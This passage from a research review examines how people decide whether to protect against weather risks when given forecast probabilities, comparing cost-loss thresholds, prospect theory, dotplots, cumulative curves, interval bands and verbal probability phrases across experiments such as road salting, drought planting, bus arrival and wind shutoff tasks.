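The threshold estimates from the drought experiments are less precise than they look, because the forecasts gave only chances of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% or 80%. A person with a threshold of 22% would have made the same choices as a person with a threshold of 34%. In the third experiment, people in the loss version with a 25% optimum planted the resistant crop in 44% of seasons, when following the optimal rule would have meant planting it in 48%, a net difference of two seasons in fifty. People in the matching gain version planted it slightly too often (51%), even though their criterion was above 25%, because they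 overrated the chance of drought.

Careless choices may also explain part of the result at the 75% threshold. Participants planted the resistant crop in 23% of seasons, though the rule called for it in only 10%, and anyone who sometimes pressed a button at random would have planted it too often. Random choices can't explain the lean toward risk at the 25% threshold in the same experiment, because they would have pushed the share slightly above the correct 48%, and it fell to 41%.

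Qin suggests that people drift toward the middle because nobody has told them the right threshold, so they start from 50% and adjust too little. Economists have found a related pattern in many kinds of decision. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber describe how people choose as if different probabilities were more alike than they are. If missing information is the cause, stating the threshold next to the probability should help, but Qin notes that nobody has tested this directly. Joslyn and LeClerc's students gained nothing from an explanation of the 17% threshold, but those students did not see the chance of freezing, so they had nothing to compare with the threshold.

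### The two halves of prospect theory

Researchers often explain risky weather decisions with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur, 2018) lists its parts as sensitivity to the size of outcomes, a greater weight on losses than on gains, and a distortion of probabilities. Two of these shift the probability at which people act, in opposite directions.

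Sensitivity to losses declines as they grow, so losing $6,000 feels less than six times as bad as losing $1,000. This makes the penalty seem smaller relative to the cost of salt, and raises the threshold, the probability at which a person will pay for protection. People also give small probabilities too much weight, as when they insure against unlikely disasters, and this lowers the threshold when the optimal one is low. They give high probabilities too little weight, so at that end both effects favor gambling over paying for protection.

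The theory is exact enough to give numbers. Someone who follows it protects when

w(p) × L^0.88 > C^0.88,

where w(p) is the weight that the person gives to a probability p:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The exponents are the median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 for choices about losses. The extra weight on losses does not affect the thresholds because every outcome is a loss. The table compares these thresholds with the criteria Qin estimated in the tornado experiments and the second drought experiment.

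| Optimal threshold | Loss sensitivity alone | With probability weighting | Estimated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| 27% | 32% | 28% | 41% |
| 50% | 54% | 64% | 48% |
| 75% | 78% | 90% | 58% |

The full version of prospect theory fits the choices badly. It predicts caution when the optimal criterion is 9%, where people took risks, and strong risk-seeking when it is 75%, where people were cautious. Loss sensitivity alone predicts the right direction at the low end, but far too small a shift. The estimated criteria refer to felt probabilities, which were somewhat higher than the stated ones, but correcting for this would not reconcile the predictions with the choices. Prospect theory correctly predicted only the small effect of framing.

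Other exponents would change the figures, but to match the low-threshold results, the weighting curve would have to give small chances too little weight instead of too much. The size of the stakes may also matter. Woodford (2023) discusses experiments in which attitudes to risk changed as the amounts grew, which the usual versions of prospect theory do not predict. A threshold measured with points worth a fraction of a cent may therefore not apply when a real crop is at stake.

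### Learning from experience, and chances close to zero

When people learn about a rare event through repeated trials instead of reading its probability, they tend to act as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. It arises partly because people may see too few trials for the rare event to occur. Someone who receives ten tornado warnings, each giving a 10% chance of a tornado, has a 35% chance of seeing none. Participants in the salting, tornado and drought games read a probability and also saw the outcome of each trial, so experience could have weakened the effect of the stated probability, as LeClerc suggests repeated false alarms might.

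The likelihood ratings are consistent with this explanation. Qin cites a 2013 experiment by Barron and Ursino in which people who learned from experience overestimated the chance of a rare event when they rated it, but gave it too little weight when they chose. The tornado participants did the same. But experience can't be the whole cause, because the survey respondents never learned an outcome and many still refused protection at 40%, and because a drought with a 35% chance is not a rare event.

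People who treat a probability near zero as zero might stay out of a shelter at a 10% chance of a tornado. That mistake would be small in Qin's data, where the expected loss was 100 points for staying out and 90 for sheltering. The tornado participants did not perceive such chances as zero, since they rated low probabilities above their stated values. The survey provides little evidence on this, because nobody in it needed to act at a 5% chance. Rounding down to zero also doesn't explain why students ignored a 20% chance of ice, but it could still matter for events much rarer than any in these experiments.

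### "So many times more likely than usual"

Protecting against a rare disaster can be justified even when its probability is low, but a low percentage may not persuade people to act. Allan Murphy suggested in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* that forecasters could compare the chance of such an event with its usual chance. LeClerc tested this with Susan Joslyn's road-salting game. On one night out of sixty, the temperature might fall to 0°F or below. Ordinary salt cost $1,000 but did not work at that temperature. A special salt that did work cost $2,000, and a manager who failed to use it when the temperature fell that low paid a $12,000 penalty.

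Some of the 286 students saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the chance of 0°F or below as a percentage, and a third group saw a comparison such as "the odds are 13.5 times greater tonight" than on a typical winter night. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 31% chance gives odds of 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. The usual odds, from about a century of winter records in Washington State, were close to 0.033 (a 3% chance), and 0.45 is 13.5 times that.

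The comparison sounds more alarming than the percentage and omits the probability, which the decision rule requires. The chance itself had risen a little less than tenfold, from about 3% to 31%. If the usual chance had been one in a thousand, the same "13.5 times" would have described a chance of only 1.3%, so a reader who does not know the usual chance cannot tell a 31% night from a 1.3% night.

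The share of students who bought the special salt differed widely between formats:

| Chance of 0°F or below | Odds compared with usual | Shown percentage | Shown relative odds | Shown temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 times | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% | 6 times | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% | 9.5 times | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% | 13.5 times | 29% | 91% | 83% |

Special salt was worth buying at all four probability levels, including 10%, where LeClerc treats its use as excessive. LeClerc counts it as justified from 17% upward because it cost a sixth of the penalty, but that calculation compares special salt with no salt. The expected low on the 10% night was 6°F, so the road was practically certain to freeze and a sensible manager would have bought ordinary salt anyway. Upgrading to special salt cost another $1,000 and removed the risk of a $12,000 penalty, so the threshold was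 1/12, or about 8%. At a 10% chance, ordinary salt had an expected cost of $1,000 + 0.10 × $12,000 = $2,200, compared with $2,000 for special salt, a saving of only $200.

Relative odds may still have worked by making people take more precautions whatever the risk. LeClerc warns of this danger, and the probability on the target night was never low enough to make the special salt a waste of money. Each cell of the table also represents about 24 students making one decision each. On the other nights, when students usually only had to decide whether to buy ordinary salt, those who saw percentages did best. Their choices had an expected cost of $1,156 a night, compared with $1,237 for relative odds and $1,207 for the temperature alone. No group saw a percentage and relative odds together, which would have warned students and also given them the probability they needed to check the warning.

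The most troubling result is that 71% of the students who saw percentages declined the special salt even at a 31% chance of a $12,000 penalty. They also did worse than students who saw only "2°F." Many people who wait for a chance of about 40% before acting would behave this way. A temperature just above the danger point apparently worries them more than a percentage well below 50%.

### People who act too soon

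Some samples lean toward caution. Demnitz (2017) found that participants in a drought task were more cautious if they had recently seen droughts. In a later paper by Demnitz and Joslyn on the same effect, participants could gain as well as lose points, and overall they protected more often than the rule warranted. According to Qin, recent droughts in that study changed people's choices without changing their likelihood ratings. This suggests that the criterion changes with experience, although Qin's method treats it as fixed.

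The form of the choice also affects how cautious people are. Han and Joslyn's participants became cautious when they could delay a school's opening instead of closing it. Padilla and colleagues' aid workers took more risk than was optimal even before anyone questioned the forecast. In Stokes and colleagues' studies of spoken forecasts, whether participants leaned toward caution or risk varied between samples.

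People within a sample also differ. In the loss version of Qin's largest experiment with a 25% optimum, the probability at which people acted averaged 37%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some acted below the optimum and others waited for a chance above 50%. A forecaster who exaggerated every risk to correct for the average tendency to wait too long would push people who already protect themselves too readily further from the right choice.

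## Does it matter which plot shows the uncertainty?

A percentage gives the chance of a single event, such as a low of 32°F or below tonight, while a plot of the whole distribution lets readers look up the chance of many. A road manager can find the chance of 32°F or below and a fruit grower the chance of 28°F or below on the same plot. But both have to work out the figure themselves, and any mistake adds to the error that many people already make by acting at too high or too low a probability. Some plots make the figure harder to work out than others, and with some, readers are inclined to skip this step.

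### Judging an area or counting dots

In the earlier example, the night's forecast has a mean of 34°F and an SD of 2°F, so the true chance of freezing is about 16%. On a density plot, the reader has to judge what share of the area lies to the left of 32°F. One way is to start from the peak at 34°F. Half the area lies to the left of the peak, and roughly a third of that half lies beyond 32°F, which gives about a sixth, close to the right answer. An easy mistake is to judge by the curve's height instead of the area. At 32°F the curve is at 61% of its peak height, so a reader who goes by height will greatly overestimate the danger.

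A quantile dotplot turns the task into counting. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, introduced the format for phone screens. Random draws from the forecast would give a different picture each time, so their method takes values at evenly spaced points of the distribution. With n dots, a common choice puts dot number k at

μ + σ × Φ⁻¹((k − 0.5)/n).

If twenty dots show the forecast for this night, the four coldest fall at 30.1, 31.1, 31.7 and 32.1°F. Three of the twenty are below freezing (32°F), which gives a 15% chance of freezing. The argument for dots, according to *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, is that they replace error-prone judgments of area with simpler perceptual ones.

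Readers can also miscount the dots, because the software stacks neighboring dots in columns, and the dot at 32.1°F may land in a column that straddles 32. A reader who includes it gets 20% instead of 15%. The aid worker, whose threshold is one in six, would then send the blankets instead of keeping them. That mistake wastes only about $50 on this night, since the blankets cost $1,000 and leaving the alpacas uncovered has an expected cost of about $950.

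Readers can also start with the risk they will accept and count dots to find the matching time or temperature. In an example from Kay and colleagues, fifty dots show when a bus might come. A rider willing to miss the bus three times in fifty counts three dots from the left and reaches the stop by the time shown there, for a 94% chance of catching it.

Part of the inspiration for using dots came from research on medical statistics, where counts can be much easier to use than percentages. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which 21% of gynecologists correctly judged a patient's chance of having breast cancer when given percentages. After training in how to turn percentages into counts, 87% did. But the gynecologists had to combine three probabilities, and someone deciding whether to salt a road needs only one, so dots could help that person much less.

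### Catching a bus

Kay and colleagues tested four kinds of plot on 541 people, most of whom already used OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals in Seattle and several other places. The plots were a density plot, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots, and a stripe plot, which marks 50 possible arrival times with thin vertical lines. Each participant saw all four, each in a different situation. In one situation, participants had to judge whether they had time to buy coffee, and used a slider to give the chance that the bus would come within ten minutes. Everyone entered a raffle for gift cards, so accurate answers earned nothing extra.

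People slightly overestimated the chances with every plot, by similar amounts. The plots differed more in how much the estimates scattered. For a true chance of 50%, the standard deviation of people's estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density plot or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes. Kay and colleagues care more about scatter than about a small consistent bias, because people can learn to allow for it.

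The 100-dot plot probably lost its advantage because people don't want to count that many dots. People can tell at a glance how many objects are in a group of up to about five, and the columns in a 20-dot plot are rarely taller than that. With 100 dots, readers seem to judge the area instead, as they would with a density plot.

As a rough calculation, suppose the chance of freezing is 45% and the manager should salt above 33%. If reading errors follow a bell curve and have no bias, a manager whose readings have an SD of 13 points will read the chance as below 33% about 18% of the time. With the dots, which lower the SD to 11 points, this happens about 14% of the time. The dots would therefore prevent roughly one wrong decision in 25 on such nights. They would not help a manager who reads 45% correctly but wants a 50% chance before paying for salt.

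Participants were also more confident in their answers with 20 dots, rating their confidence at 81 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for 100 dots. More confident answers tended to be more accurate only with 20 dots, and even there the relationship was weak. Participants rated the density plot higher for visual appeal, at 66 out of 100 compared with 43 for the 20-dot plot. A few people did not want to see the uncertainty at all. Five feared that it would make a missed bus their own fault, whereas now they could "just blame the app."

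*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) directly compared people's judgments of a chance with their decisions about how to act on it. It found that the decisions were more accurate than the equivalent judgments, although earlier research had found the reverse. The differences were modest, but the study concluded that researchers cannot safely substitute judgments for decisions when testing visualizations.

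Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, filled this gap for buses. They recruited experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analyzed data from 408 of them. Each participant saw the same type of display for all 40 decisions about when to arrive at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come and how many coins they had earned. Participants received $1.25 plus a bonus of between $0.96 and $2.40, based on their coins.

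In one version, the participant was watching television before meeting friends for brunch. Each minute at home earned 8 coins, each minute at brunch earned 14, and each minute waiting at the stop cost 14. Leaving home a minute later was therefore worth 22 coins if the participant still caught the bus. Someone who missed it had to wait for a later bus and lost time at brunch. The researchers based these values on a survey that asked ten regular riders how much money would make up for being late.

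One of the ten displays gave only the most likely arrival time. Three added a sentence with the time at or after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The others were an interval plot with 50% and 95% ranges, a density plot, a density plot with the 50% range marked, dotplots with 20 and 50 dots, and a cumulative curve. The height of the cumulative curve at any time showed the chance that the bus had not yet come. Readers of such a curve don't have to count dots or judge areas. On a frost forecast, they would find 32°F on the axis and read the chance of freezing from the curve's height there.

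Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its expected payoff as a share of the best possible expected payoff, so the score did not depend on when a particular bus happened to come. By the end, participants shown a 50-dot plot scored about 97%, 5 percentage points more than those shown only the most likely arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 4 points lower than in the other group. Participants shown the cumulative curve did nearly as well, followed by those shown the 20-dot plot. Those shown density plots or intervals did worse than all three groups.

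The cumulative curve's success is surprising because designers often consider it too difficult for the public. Kay and colleagues had left it out of their experiment, noting that people in a 1987 study by Ibrekk and Morgan found such curves unfamiliar and struggled to read an average from them. But a rider choosing when to leave needs to know how likely the bus is to have come by a given time, not the average arrival time, and the curve shows this directly. Participants also had 40 rounds of feedback in which to learn to read it, so someone who sees it once in a newspaper might do less well.

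Among the written displays, the 99% and 60% versions came close to the 20-dot plot, but participants with the 85% version hardly improved over the 40 rounds and did about as badly as those with no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a sentence with a single probability suits only riders who want to take that much risk. A rider who can't be late for a meeting may want the 99% time, while someone going to a casual lunch may accept 85%. Wilks raised the same objection to yes-or-no weather forecasts.

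That argument explains why one sentence might work better than another, but it does not easily explain why both 60% and 99% beat 85%. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people read 85% as nearly certain and took too much risk, while the lower 60% made them careful. Chance could also have played a part, since each display had only about 40 participants.

### The ice-cream seller

The largest experiment on forecast formats was a game that the UK Met Office launched in 2011 to learn how to show uncertainty on its website. Members of the public helped an ice cream seller plan his work around the weather. In *The Met Office Weather Game*, Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019) analyzed the answers of 8,220 people who finished it. These players were somewhat older and better educated than internet users in general, and they played for fun and the chance of a small prize.

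The game lasted four imaginary weeks. Each week, players chose which of two towns was more likely to reach 20°C on Saturday, and which three of four work shifts were least likely to have rain. They also stated how likely each event was, in steps of 10%. The game assigned each player one of seven temperature formats and one of nine rain formats. The temperature formats included tables and line graphs that showed no uncertainty, others that showed a 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile), and a graph with both a 50% and a 90% band. The rain formats combined a weather symbol with a percentage, a bar, an umbrella picture, or a rating of low, medium or high.

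The scoring rewarded players for stating the correct probability. If C is the stated chance of rain and x is 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not, the score is

100 × (0.25 − (x − C)²).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%. A player who states 80% scores 21 if it rains and −39 if it stays dry, for an average of 0.8 × 21 − 0.2 × 39 = 9 points. A player who claims to be certain of rain scores 25 or −75, for an average of 5. Stating the true chance gives the best average, but on a single day claiming certainty will usually score more.

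The designers wanted players to experience this kind of bad luck. The game drew each outcome at random, so about two in ten players who saw an 80% chance of rain got a dry day. Feedback came in traffic-light colors: green for a correct choice that turned out well, red for a wrong choice that turned out badly, and amber for a correct choice that turned out badly or a wrong one that turned out well. The Met Office's staff avoided the words "lucky" and "unlucky" in case players concluded that forecasting was a matter of luck, and used messages such as "You provided good advice, but on this occasion it rained." Stephens and colleagues judged players against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. They do not report whether an unlucky result changed anyone's later answers, so the game gives no evidence on whether bad luck discourages people from using probabilities.

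For rain forecasts, players who saw a plain percentage chose the right shifts more often than players who saw a bar without a number, even though the bar carried the same information. Adding a bar to the percentage neither helped nor hurt. When players had to state the probability, those who saw only the bar did at least as well as those who saw the percentage, possibly because the bar's length was easy to match to the row of buttons on which they answered. Joslyn and Nichols had also found that people understood percentages more easily than frequencies in weather forecasts, and speculated that Americans' long familiarity with percentage forecasts of rain might explain it.

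The word rating "low" covered every chance of rain from 0% to 20%, so players who saw it on a shift with no chance of rain thought that some rain was possible. Symbols could also mislead players. In the fourth week, one shift had a 90% chance of drizzle and another had a 70% chance of heavy showers. Many players who saw only symbols or ratings thought the heavy showers were more likely, and some still made this mistake when they could see the percentages.

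The temperature results were less consistent. In one week, only the graph with two bands contained enough information to identify the right town, and over 70% of the players who had it chose correctly. In another week, the same graph led to more mistakes than the simpler displays of uncertainty. Stephens and colleagues tentatively favor the line graph with a single 90% band, but warn that four situations are too few to be conclusive.

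Players chose differently with a table than with a line graph, even when neither showed uncertainty. On two questions the two towns had the same forecast for Saturday, so players without uncertainty information should have split evenly. They did not, apparently because they noticed the temperatures on neighboring days. The gap between the table and the line graph was about as large as the gap between formats with and without uncertainty, so when a test changes both the layout and the uncertainty information, it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong one.

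When every player had enough information to answer, those who also saw the uncertainty chose correctly about as often as those who did not, so the extra information did not confuse people. Players with less education benefited from it too. Among those whose highest qualification was the GCSE, the exam that British pupils take at about 16, 69% of those who saw percentages got all four rain questions right, compared with 86% of graduates. Only 15% of GCSE-level players who saw just a weather symbol did so, according to Stephens and colleagues. Part of the gap between 15% and 69% arose because symbols alone did not give enough information to answer every question without guessing. Still, the 17-point gap between GCSE-level players and graduates looks small beside the difference that percentages made.

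The probability estimates are less dependable than the choices. About 15% of players seem to have answered the rain question backward, giving the chance that it would stay dry. Players also never had to weigh a cost against a loss. The game measured whether they could identify the more likely event. A road manager needs to do that too, but it isn't enough to decide whether to buy salt.

Two smaller experiments from 2015 also used temperature forecasts. In *Communication of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues asked students at the University of Exeter to choose among statements about the temperature up to five days ahead, and paid them if the statement they chose came true. Students who saw the uncertainty chose better on average than students who saw a single temperature, and they answered faster with a bar graph than with a table. Tak, Toet and van Erp showed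 140 people seven kinds of line and fan chart and asked them for the chance that the temperature would pass a given value. According to Stephens and colleagues, people read the charts too optimistically, and no chart was clearly best.

### When the band touches the line

Many forecasts cover a stretch of time, such as wind speed over the next hour. Designers usually draw these as a line for the middle of the forecast with a shaded band around it, and the reader has to judge whether the wind will pass a critical speed. Electricity companies in dry parts of California make this judgment when strong winds could bring trees into power lines and start a fire. They can cut the power in advance (a "public safety power shutoff"), but this leaves homes and public services without electricity.

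Laura Matzen of Sandia National Laboratories and colleagues studied this decision with a laboratory task in *Decisions in the Balance*. In four experiments, participants saw uncertain wind forecasts and decided whether to shut down a circuit. The researchers varied the chance that the wind would cross a critical speed. In the first experiment, each participant saw 15 visual formats and five text formats. In the second, participants could choose which visual format to look at, and in the third they could combine several. The participants in the fourth were professional grid operators who had dealt with real shutoffs.

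The same wind forecasts could lead to very different decisions depending on how the researchers drew them. Participants relied mainly on how wide the drawn uncertainty was and whether any part of it crossed the critical line, even when they could switch between formats or combine them. The professionals shut off the power more readily overall, but the same visual cues influenced them. Their caution may have been sensible, since they know how much damage a wildfire does, but their sensitivity to the drawing is harder to defend because the drawing doesn't change that damage.

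The width of a band depends on how much of the probability the designer puts inside it. A 95% band is always wider than a 50% band for the same forecast, so it reaches the critical line sooner. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports that participants in earlier shutoff experiments made more cautious decisions with a 95% band than with a 50% band. A designer who picks 95% because it is conventional in scientific papers may cause shutoffs that would not have happened with a 50% band.

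This shortcut isn't always a mistake. An interval that contains a share c of the probability, with equal amounts left out on either side, leaves (1 − c)/2 beyond each edge. When the upper edge of a 50% band touches the critical speed, the chance of exceeding that speed is 25%. When the edge of a 95% band touches it, the chance is only 2.5%. Acting as soon as the band touches the line is therefore the right rule when

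(1 − c)/2 = C/L, that is, when c = 1 − 2 × C/L.

The table gives the matching band for several of the thresholds that have come up so far.

| Action threshold | Example | Matching band |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Drying raisins | 94% |
| 12.5% | Gritting winter roads | 75% |
| 17% | Sending blankets to alpaca farmers | 67% |
| 25% | Planting a drought-resistant crop | 50% |
| 33% | Salting the road at a $3,000 penalty | 33% |
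| 50% | Saturday nights in the Penn State game | None: use the middle line |

A raisin grower who follows the shortcut does almost perfectly with a 95% band, but with a 50% band would leave the fruit out until the chance of rain reached 25%. The road company, by contrast, would act too early with a 95% band, salting whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 2.5% when it should wait until the chance reaches 33%. Neither band is better in general, and a forecaster who publishes only one chooses the threshold for every reader who takes the shortcut.

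When the threshold for acting is above 50%, a reader who acts as soon as the band touches the line acts too early, whichever band the plot shows. The reader should wait until the whole band is past the line, using a band that contains 2 × C/L − 1 of the probability. For a threshold of 75%, that is a 50% band.

Fygenson and colleagues chose a 50% band for their own wind forecasts, and we can use their payoffs to check how closely it fits the shortcut. A choice that turned out to be correct earned 5 cents. Shutting off the power always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on lost 10 cents if the wind crossed 50 mph. If p is the chance of crossing, leaving the power on earns 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p cents on average, and shutting it off earns 5p − 2. These are equal when p is 0.35, so shutting off is the better choice above 35%, and a 30% band would match the shortcut exactly.

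The 50% band worked anyway because the forecast chance of high wind was always 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%. At 25% the band at most touched the line, and at 50% it clearly crossed it. Anyone who shut off the power only when the band crossed the line would have made the best choice every time without thinking about probabilities. At a 30% chance, the band would have crossed the line and this rule would have given the wrong answer, though the mistake would have cost only 1 cent. In a related experiment, *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues drew separate forecast lines instead of a band, and the best point to switch was again between 25% and 50%.

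A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that people understand the band, because the designer may have happened to choose a width that made the shortcut correct. Changing the payoffs while keeping the drawing the same would distinguish understanding from use of the shortcut. Roulston and colleagues did this by varying the penalty for an icy road between days of the week.

In a forecast over time, a band usually shows the uncertainty at each moment, but the operator needs the chance that the wind will cross the line at some point in the hour. Suppose a gust has a 20% chance of crossing the line early in the hour and a separate 20% chance of crossing it late. The chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, just enough to justify a shutoff at Fygenson and colleagues' payoffs. A 50% band drawn moment by moment would stay below the line, because the chance at each moment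 never reaches 25%. The experimenters avoided this problem by counting how many of the simulated forecasts crossed the line at their highest point and positioning the charts to match, but the band in a real wind forecast is not guaranteed to reflect the chance of a crossing during the hour.

### Mistaking a range for a high and a low

Some readers do not realize that an interval shows uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues describe an error from the work of Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn (2013), in which people shown an interval for the daytime high temperature read its lower end as that night's low. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error, because the reader treats a statement about chance as a statement of fact. The mistake is understandable, since weather forecasts often give two temperatures for a day, the high and the low.

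Mistaking the lower end of an interval for the overnight low could lead to bad decisions in either direction. Suppose tomorrow's high will probably be 40°F, with an interval from 35 to 45°F. A road manager who takes 35°F for the overnight low will leave the road unsalted, although the forecast does not cover the night. Now suppose the forecast is for the overnight low, with a 16% chance of freezing and a 95% interval from 30.1 to 37.9°F. A manager who takes 30.1°F for the low will believe that ice is certain and buy salt.

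That second manager behaves like someone who salts whenever the interval touches freezing, but for a different reason. A person using that shortcut might learn to salt less often if the penalty fell or if someone explained what the interval contains. A person who thinks ice is certain has no reason to change as long as the penalty exceeds the price of the salt. Researchers can't tell the two apart from their choices alone, so they also have to ask people what they think the ends of the interval mean. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to make this error with written forecasts than with drawings, and a sentence can state that both numbers refer to tonight's low.

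## How do written forecasts compare with pictures?

A written forecast can give a one-in-five chance of ice as a percentage ("20%"), a frequency ("1 in 5" or "20 in 100") or a phrase ("ice is unlikely"). Researchers who compare text with pictures have usually tested only one or two of these written formats, and their pictures have ranged from rows of small icons to shaded maps. Some found that pictures make people more cautious, and others found the opposite, partly because they treated all text, or all pictures, as one format.

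### Percentages, frequencies and phrases

Percentages and frequencies seem to lead to similar decisions. With either format, the students Joslyn and LeClerc tested decided about equally well whether to salt the road. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) found no consistent advantage for either.

The choice can still affect how large a risk seems. According to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), people thought a risk of death was higher when they read it as a number out of 1,000 than when they read it as a probability. The difference was smaller when they also received context for the number. Ripberger and colleagues describe a study in which the same risk seemed higher to pregnant women as "1 in 5" than as "20 in 100," although they understood both equally well.

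Readers can disagree much more about what a phrase means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), researchers in Scotland asked 112 users of avalanche forecasts and 19 professional forecasters to put numbers on three common phrases.

| Phrase | Users' average | Forecasters' average | Range among forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 28% | 23% | 2% to 50% |
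| Likely | 50% | 48% | 8% to 64% |
| Very likely | 72% | 72% | 28% to 90% |

The averages agree well, but a reader gets the forecast from one forecaster, whose meaning may differ from the average of the 19. Suppose a forecaster writes that ice is "possible" and means 50%. A road manager who reads this as 28% and faces a $3,000 penalty will leave the road unsalted, at an expected cost of $1,500, when salting would cost $1,000. If the forecaster instead means 2%, an aid worker who reads 28% will spend $1,000 on blankets to avoid an expected loss of $120.

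People can also take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the event is worse. In an example from Ripberger and colleagues, someone who takes a "slight chance" of rain to mean 1% to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%. Someone who then applies the cost-loss rule counts the damage twice, because the rule's probability threshold for acting is already lower for a worse event. The higher estimate might still improve some decisions, since many people wait for too high a probability when the threshold is low.

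In medicine, words tend to make risks seem larger than numbers do. *Words or numbers?* (2014) combined ten comparisons of ways to describe the side effects of treatments. People who read a verbal description rated side effects as more likely than people who read a number, by about 0.8 to 1.4 points on a rating scale. This may be partly because European drug regulators call a side effect "common" when it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, so anyone who takes the word in its everyday sense will guess too high. With weather, readers could instead guess too low. If a forecaster writes "likely" to mean 70%, the average reader of Scottish avalanche forecasts will think the chance is 50%.

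Verbal forecasts can also sound like advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and that numbers do the reverse. "Ice is unlikely" may therefore suggest to a manager that they shouldn't salt. At a 20% chance of ice, not salting is the right choice if the penalty is $3,000 but the wrong one if it is $6,000.

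### When a number comes with a story

A forecast of an unusual event often includes some of the evidence behind it, and readers may pay more attention to the evidence than to the probability. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports two studies of this with lay people. In a presentation of the work, Peters describes a test in which 58 people, nearly all graduate students, read three made-up intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack. The forecasts gave a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of an attack, a narrative from an intelligence report, and a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries.

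Participants with high numeracy, or skill with numbers, relied more on the stated chance when judging likelihood. Although the group was highly educated, those with low numeracy gave similar ratings whether the chance was 1% or 10%, and relied more on their impression of the narrative.

*Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007), a University of Oregon dissertation, compared forecasts that included a narrative of the evidence with forecasts that gave only a short summary. Some forecasts also stated the chance of an attack, either 5% or 20%, as a percentage or a frequency. The narrative influenced how likely and how serious an attack seemed more than the stated chance did. Yet readers considered forecasts with numbers more useful than forecasts with only a narrative.

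A forecaster who says 5% has presumably already taken the evidence into account, so a reader who raises that figure because the evidence sounds alarming counts the evidence twice. But readers may have reason to doubt a number that does not seem to fit the evidence beside it. These studies measured what people thought of a threat, not how much they would pay for protection, so they do not show how much a narrative changes decisions.

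*The narrative bias revisited* reports that stories about individual cases most strongly affected people's general, non-numerical rating of risk, which predicted their intentions better than their probability estimates did. The estimates mostly followed the statistics. A road manager who reads about last winter's fatal crash might therefore correctly report a 20% chance of ice and still salt the roads more readily than before. In Qin's terms, the story would have lowered the manager's criterion for acting without changing the perceived probability.

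### The same chance in different words

Even with a plain percentage, the forecaster must choose which outcome to name. A 90% chance that the road will freeze is also a 10% chance that it won't. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Being the Decider* describes an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people were much more likely to salt the road when the forecast gave the chance of freezing. At a 90% chance of freezing, salting is the better choice whenever the penalty for leaving a freezing road unsalted is more than about 1.1 times the cost of salt, so giving the chance of not freezing probably led to expensive mistakes. Some people may have thought about the good outcome because the forecast named it, and others may have mistaken the 10% for the chance of ice.

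The effect can occur even when people read the forecast correctly. In an example from Teigen (2025), a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds alarming, while an 80% chance of no pandemic sounds reassuring. Framing had only a small effect in Qin's drought experiments, but Qin varied how the payoffs were presented, and the forecast always gave the chance of drought. Changing which event the forecast describes may have a larger effect.

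The choice between "can" and "will" also matters. In the studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, people tended to choose the most extreme values when saying what "can" happen and more likely values when saying what "will" happen. For a night with a mean forecast of 34°F and a 95% interval from 30.1 to 37.9°F, a forecaster could truthfully write that the low "can reach 30°F" or that it "will probably be near 34°F." The first wording makes salting sound necessary and the second makes it sound wasteful, but neither gives the 16% chance of freezing that the manager needs.

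No wording works best everywhere. Ripberger and colleagues found that naming the unwanted outcome encourages precautions in some settings and discourages them in others. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by giving both probabilities, as in "a 20% chance of ice and an 80% chance of no ice," though this makes the sentence longer.

### Icons and frequencies

An icon array shows a probability as a grid of small shapes, with some colored differently. For example, a grid of 100 houses with 20 on fire shows a 20% chance. Icon arrays and written frequencies, such as "20 out of 100", both give one exact figure, unlike density plots or intervals. Matzen, Howell and colleagues compared the two in *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns of Decision Making* (2023) to find out whether drawing a probability changes decisions when the number stays the same.

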